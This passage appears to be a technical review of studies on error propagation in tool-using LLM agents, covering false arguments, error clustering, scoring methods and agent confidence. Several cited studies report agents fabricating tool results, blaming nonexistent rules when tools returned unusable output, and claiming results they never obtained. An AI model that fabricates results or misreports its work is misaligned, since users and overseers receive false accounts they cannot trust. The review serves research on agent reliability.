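Suppose an agent rearranging a trip uses a false booking number and cancels the train to Edinburgh instead of the Friday flight. If it then books a replacement for the flight, the false number has caused a second error, because the user still has the original flight. If the agent also reserves a car for the wrong month, that mistake may share a cause with the false number, but the number didn't cause it. Blocking the false number would prevent the duplicate flight but not the mistake with the car. The third claim is mainly useful for choosing a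 model.

### What an average error rate can predict

If each call has a 1% chance of a false argument and errors are independent, the chance that 50 calls are all correct is

0.99^50 = 0.605

Now suppose the same 1% average comes from two kinds of task. The agent has a 10% error rate in one task out of ten and makes no errors in the rest. The share of tasks with 50 correct calls is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9^50 = 0.9 + 0.0005, or about 90%

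Both agents average one error in every two tasks. The first agent's errors affect about 40% of its tasks, while the second agent's fall in only 10%, with about five in each. A developer therefore can't work out from an average error rate how many long tasks will be free of errors. If tasks differ in difficulty but errors are independent within each task, multiplying the average accuracy per call by itself, once for each call, gives the lowest possible share of tasks without errors. Even slight clustering makes a large difference, since the correlation between errors in any two of the second agent's calls is only 0.09.

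The two agents also differ in how likely they are to make an error right after another one. For the first agent, the chance stays at 1%. For the second, an error means that the task is one of the difficult ones, so the chance rises to 10%, compared with 0.9% after a correct call. The second agent is therefore 11 times as likely to make an error after an error as after a correct call, although no error has caused another.

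Suppose software now catches and repairs 80% of false arguments before they do any harm.

| Where the errors are | All 50 calls correct, no repair | With 80% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over tasks | 60.5% | 90.5% |
| In one task out of ten | 90.1% | 93.6% |

Repair helps the first agent far more. For the second, it makes more sense to hand the whole task to a person after the first error the software catches. That would transfer nearly all the difficult tasks and none of the easy ones, though sometimes an uncaught error would already have done harm. For the first agent, the same policy would interrupt a third of all tasks. False alarms would also cause interruptions. A check that wrongly flags 5% of correct calls, the rate used to test the Latent Critic, would interrupt about 92% of error-free 50-call tasks at least once.

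Real errors seem to cluster. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. A built-in planner calculates how many steps remain, and a step counts as wrong if it increases that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance that all 20 are right, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

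### The effect of one inserted error

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tests the first claim by changing a single argument. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out the right result and compare the run with it. A run is correct only if it passes all the checks that apply:

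- The agent called every required tool, in the right order where order matters.
- The arguments that reached the tools match the user's request.
- Any changes to records are the ones the user asked for.
- The final answer includes the required values, and the correct tool results support everything it reports.

To test this validator, Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls and got the original result every time. On 85 runs that people had also marked, the validator's verdict differed from the majority's 18 times. The recalculated results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and were ambiguous in the other two. The markers worked from reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't contain the answer.

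In the main experiment, software changed one argument in the agent's first call before the tool received it. The new value was wrong but fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off. Gurram compared each of these runs with an unchanged run of the same task by the same model.

| Pairs of runs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
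| All 1,085 pairs, seven models | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| The 376 pairs in which the changed run had at least one call and none failed validation | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

The first row is the cleaner comparison, because the second selects runs by what happened after the change. Of the 516 tasks that the models got right without the change, they got 286 wrong with it. In 157 of those, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In the others, it left out a required call (48), refused (39), claimed a result it did not have (27) or failed in some other way (15).

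This is good evidence that a false argument makes the task's result wrong, but weaker evidence that it causes further mistakes. The validator fails any run in which the agent doesn't repeat the changed call correctly, so the failures partly reflect the inserted error. If the agent reports Manchester's weather as London's, the user gets a wrong answer even if the agent made no new mistake. The tasks also seem to need only a few calls. Because the agent had originally written the right value, it may notice the mismatch more or less easily than a mistake of its own.

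The effect was close to zero for two models, but this doesn't show that they are robust. Gemini-2.0-Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 changed runs, so the software rarely had an argument to change. The model often wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply, and the program accepted the answer without running the call. The model was already wrong in 95% of the unchanged runs.

The measured effect depends just as much on how the answers are marked. When a panel of three models judged the answers, the effect on the same pairs was 2.5 points instead of 22.0. Earlier versions of the paper also gave a probability of about 0.62 that an error would spread. Gurram withdrew that figure because the calculation mostly selected runs in which the agent's own malformed calls failed, so the inserted value usually never reached a tool.

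The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompt gave them a call format containing `{"param": "value"}` but no schemas. Some models sent "param" as an argument name, which closely resembles placeholder copying. In a rerun that included the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when no errors were inserted rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Longer chains and exact scoring

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's own mistakes affect a longer chain of calls. In each task, the agent sends a number to a tool, gets a new number back, and picks the next tool based on whether that number is odd or even. The agent never sees the formula that produces the numbers. An invocation, or single call, is correct if both the tool and the argument are right.

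Each model worked under two conditions. In one, the researchers gave it a correct history before every step. In the other, it continued from its own results. If *p* is its accuracy with the correct history and *g* its accuracy with its own, the loss from earlier mistakes is

*L* = 1 − *g*/*p*

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all the steps in chains of each length.

| Calls in the chain | Correct history (*p*) | Own history (*g*) | Loss (*L*) |
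|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

A second small model, ALLaM-2-7B, also lost 68% of its accuracy in chains of six calls. The larger Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps, so the test could not measure how its errors would spread.

Most of this loss comes from the scoring. The test compares each call with one fixed chain of correct numbers. After a mistake, the agent has a different number and can't get back to the chain because it doesn't know the formulas, so the test marks every later call wrong, however well the agent follows the rules. None of the 869 calls that models made after a mistake counted as correct.

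Noorain and colleagues recognized this problem and rescored the same replies, giving credit for any call that followed correctly from the number the agent actually had. On this measure, an earlier mistake lowered the chance of a correct call by about 15% for Llama and 32% for ALLaM, with wide uncertainty for both. The models got somewhat worse after a mistake, but by far less than the 70% loss suggests.

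Exact scoring is still reasonable for predicting the final result. If an agent sends the same false booking number to five tools, the user gets five wrong results, even if the agent copied the number correctly each time. But those five results don't show that the agent is becoming less reliable.

The study also can't show what effect false arguments have. All 389 errors that models made with a correct history were wrong choices of tool. The argument was a number the agent only had to copy from the previous result, and no model got it wrong.

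### What follows an agent's own first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes in 2,518 agent runs across software engineering, terminal work and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, if there was one. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake.

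Mistakes also tended to follow one another. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, and in terminal work the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The second agent in the arithmetic above had a ratio of 11 without any error causing another, so a ratio of this size could come partly from hard tasks.

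Rahman and colleagues also had judging models label each mistake as new or caused by an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that some errors cause others. But two judges agreed only moderately on this distinction (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest group of mistakes, but only 35% of them were new. In 46% of runs that went wrong, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. False arguments could fit this pattern. For example, an agent might invent a booking number because it wrongly decided that it didn't need to look up the booking. The study can't confirm this, because it has no separate figure for false arguments, and the judges' agreement on its most detailed categories was only 0.30.

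After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software engineering tasks but only 19% of terminal tasks. In software engineering, the agents overlooked the mistake when reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so this feedback may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a false argument in a tool call is probably a much weaker sign of eventual failure when it triggers a clear error than when the tool accepts it.

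### Made-up results and made-up arguments

An agent that invents a booking number might also invent the result of a call. In both cases the agent fills a gap with something plausible, so a link between the two errors would support the second claim.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would invent results when a tool it was required to call returned unusable output. For example, a request for an account balance might return "#Zx!!" with a success status. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or blamed a rule or limitation that didn't exist.

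The model gave dishonest answers in 14.1% of 688 cases. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value. Telling the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate to 0.9%. Similarly, in *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 stopped fabricating once the form gave it a way to decline.

False arguments can also produce an empty result, as when the factory agent made up a station number. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, empty results with a success status led to dishonest answers in 8.1% of cases. An invented identifier could therefore cause a false report even if the model has no wider tendency to invent things. But the study was designed around correct calls and did not measure whether the same models also send false arguments.

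*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, "hallucination escape", in which a fix removes wrong tool calls in one setting but causes more in others. The researchers tested five published fixes on two models, using six versions of the tool descriptions. On average, the fixes reduced errors by 8.0 percentage points on the version they were tuned on, but the increases on the other five versions added up to 13.5 points, or 2.7 points per version. No fix lowered either model's average error rate across all six versions.

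Qi and colleagues offer some evidence against a single underlying weakness, since wrong tools and wrong argument values seem to have partly different causes. They measured how strongly each model favored certain tools and argument names when it couldn't see the schema. When those habits conflicted with the real schema, a model made more errors on requests where its habit was stronger. The correlation was 0.58 to 0.72 for choosing the wrong tool but only 0.30 to 0.38 for argument values. Their remedy, which directs the model's attention to the current schema, cut wrong-tool errors by 4 to 15 points and value errors by less than one point. This study doesn't cover what agents tell users about results either.

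Gurram recorded both arguments and made-up results in the same runs, but most of the agents that made up results had not run a tool at all, so there was no argument to check. The share of runs with a made-up result ranged from zero to 42.5% across 13 models and was higher for models that called tools less often.

*ToolMATH* (2026) had people label the failures in each run, including wrong argument values, and mapped which kinds occurred together. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* also looks at argument failures that occur together. Counting errors that occur together can't settle the second claim, because a difficult task could produce several kinds of error in the same run.

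### Comparing whole models

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) gives some evidence on the third claim. It tested 17 models on 108 long tasks that used real applications and found no significant correlation between how often a model's tool calls failed with an error and how many tasks the model completed. Within most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them.

These findings are compatible because a model that tries more things may cause more errors and learn from the error messages, while each model still gets more errors on its harder tasks. The comparison also could not have detected a weak link, since with only 17 models a correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant. It covers only calls that visibly failed, for any reason, so it omits errors such as a false booking number that the server accepted.

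A fair measure would divide a model's false arguments by the number of arguments it had to supply. Otherwise Gemini-2.0-Flash, which called hardly any tools, would look excellent in Gurram's tests. The measure should also cover several versions of each schema. In the study by Qi and colleagues, renaming the right tool raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong-tool errors from 22.7% to 50.4%. Such changes to a schema might also change how models rank.

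### Whether doubt at single steps predicts failure

A developer could also monitor an agent's stated confidence. Lin and colleagues asked agents at each step how confident they were in the current action and how likely they were to complete the task. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for separating successful runs from failed ones. HotpotQA questions took about three steps on average, while ALFWorld tasks allowed up to 50.

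| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each step so far, multiplied together | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Stated chance of completing the task | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Low confidence in individual steps helped predict failure, but on the long tasks the step count predicted it at least as well. Successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail. The product of the step confidences also falls with every step, so it partly reflects the step count. Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in runs that failed. But for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, both kinds of confidence ranked runs better than the step count did.

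Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't give the chance of completing a task. Suppose that a single coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. An agent that gives both steps a confidence of 50% is calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both succeed is

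*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Confidence in the separate steps doesn't reveal *ρ*.

The agents also showed little doubt at their first wrong step, when it would have been most useful. In ALFWorld, average confidence in that action was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. Both models later became far too optimistic about the whole task. Over the last ten possible steps, Qwen overstated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83.

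The errors predicted failure much more strongly than the doubt did. Qwen succeeded in 10% of the runs with a wrong step. The published totals imply that it succeeded in about 78% of the others. For Llama, the figures were 8% and about 71%. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent returned to a position as good as the one before the mistake, but it usually ran out of steps before finishing. These comparisons mix easy and hard games, so part of the gap is due to the games' difficulty.

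### A fair test

A fair test would use early false arguments as the predictor and later failure as the outcome, while holding the model and the task constant. It could work like this:

1. One model attempts each of a set of long tasks many times from the same starting point.
2. Software and human reviewers trace the source of every argument in the first ten calls. They mark runs with an ungrounded value and keep copied samples, placeholders and invented identifiers separate.
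3. The researchers score only what happens after the tenth call. They count errors that follow from the false value separately from errors that don't.
4. They compare runs of the same task by the same model, which keeps difficulty and general capability constant.
5. In a random half of the runs with a false value, they correct it, undo its effects and let the agent continue.

The last step distinguishes between the first two claims. If the corrected runs do as well as runs that never had a false value, the false value caused the harm. If they still fail more often, it was a sign of some other problem. The corrected history should contain only the right call because *Feedback That Backfires* found that a failed call left in the context becomes more likely to recur.

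The early errors should also predict failure better than simpler signals do, such as the number of steps or the total number of errors. Skipped lookups may also predict failure, since agents on SafeActBench nearly always succeeded once they had finished their lookups. To test the third claim, the researchers would repeat the study with many models and check whether the rate of false arguments predicts reliability better than a general capability score does.

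Such a study would be large but feasible. If 5% of runs have an early false argument, and half of those runs fail later compared with 30% of the rest, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take roughly 1,000 runs. Studying copied examples separately would take many more runs if they are rarer.

No published study appears to have tested whether these errors predict failure in long tasks when difficulty is held constant. Lin and colleagues came closest, because each model played most ALFWorld games several times. For Qwen, the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistakes was 0.079 across all runs but 0.035 when they compared runs of the same game, so difficulty accounted for more than half of the correlation.

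Counting only the commands that the household simulator did not allow, which are probably the closest equivalent to a bad tool call, gave a stronger link. Within the same game, the correlation was 0.18 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama. These results modestly support using early bad calls as a warning, but they don't show whether one bad command led to the next. The simulator may well also allow a command that names the wrong object.
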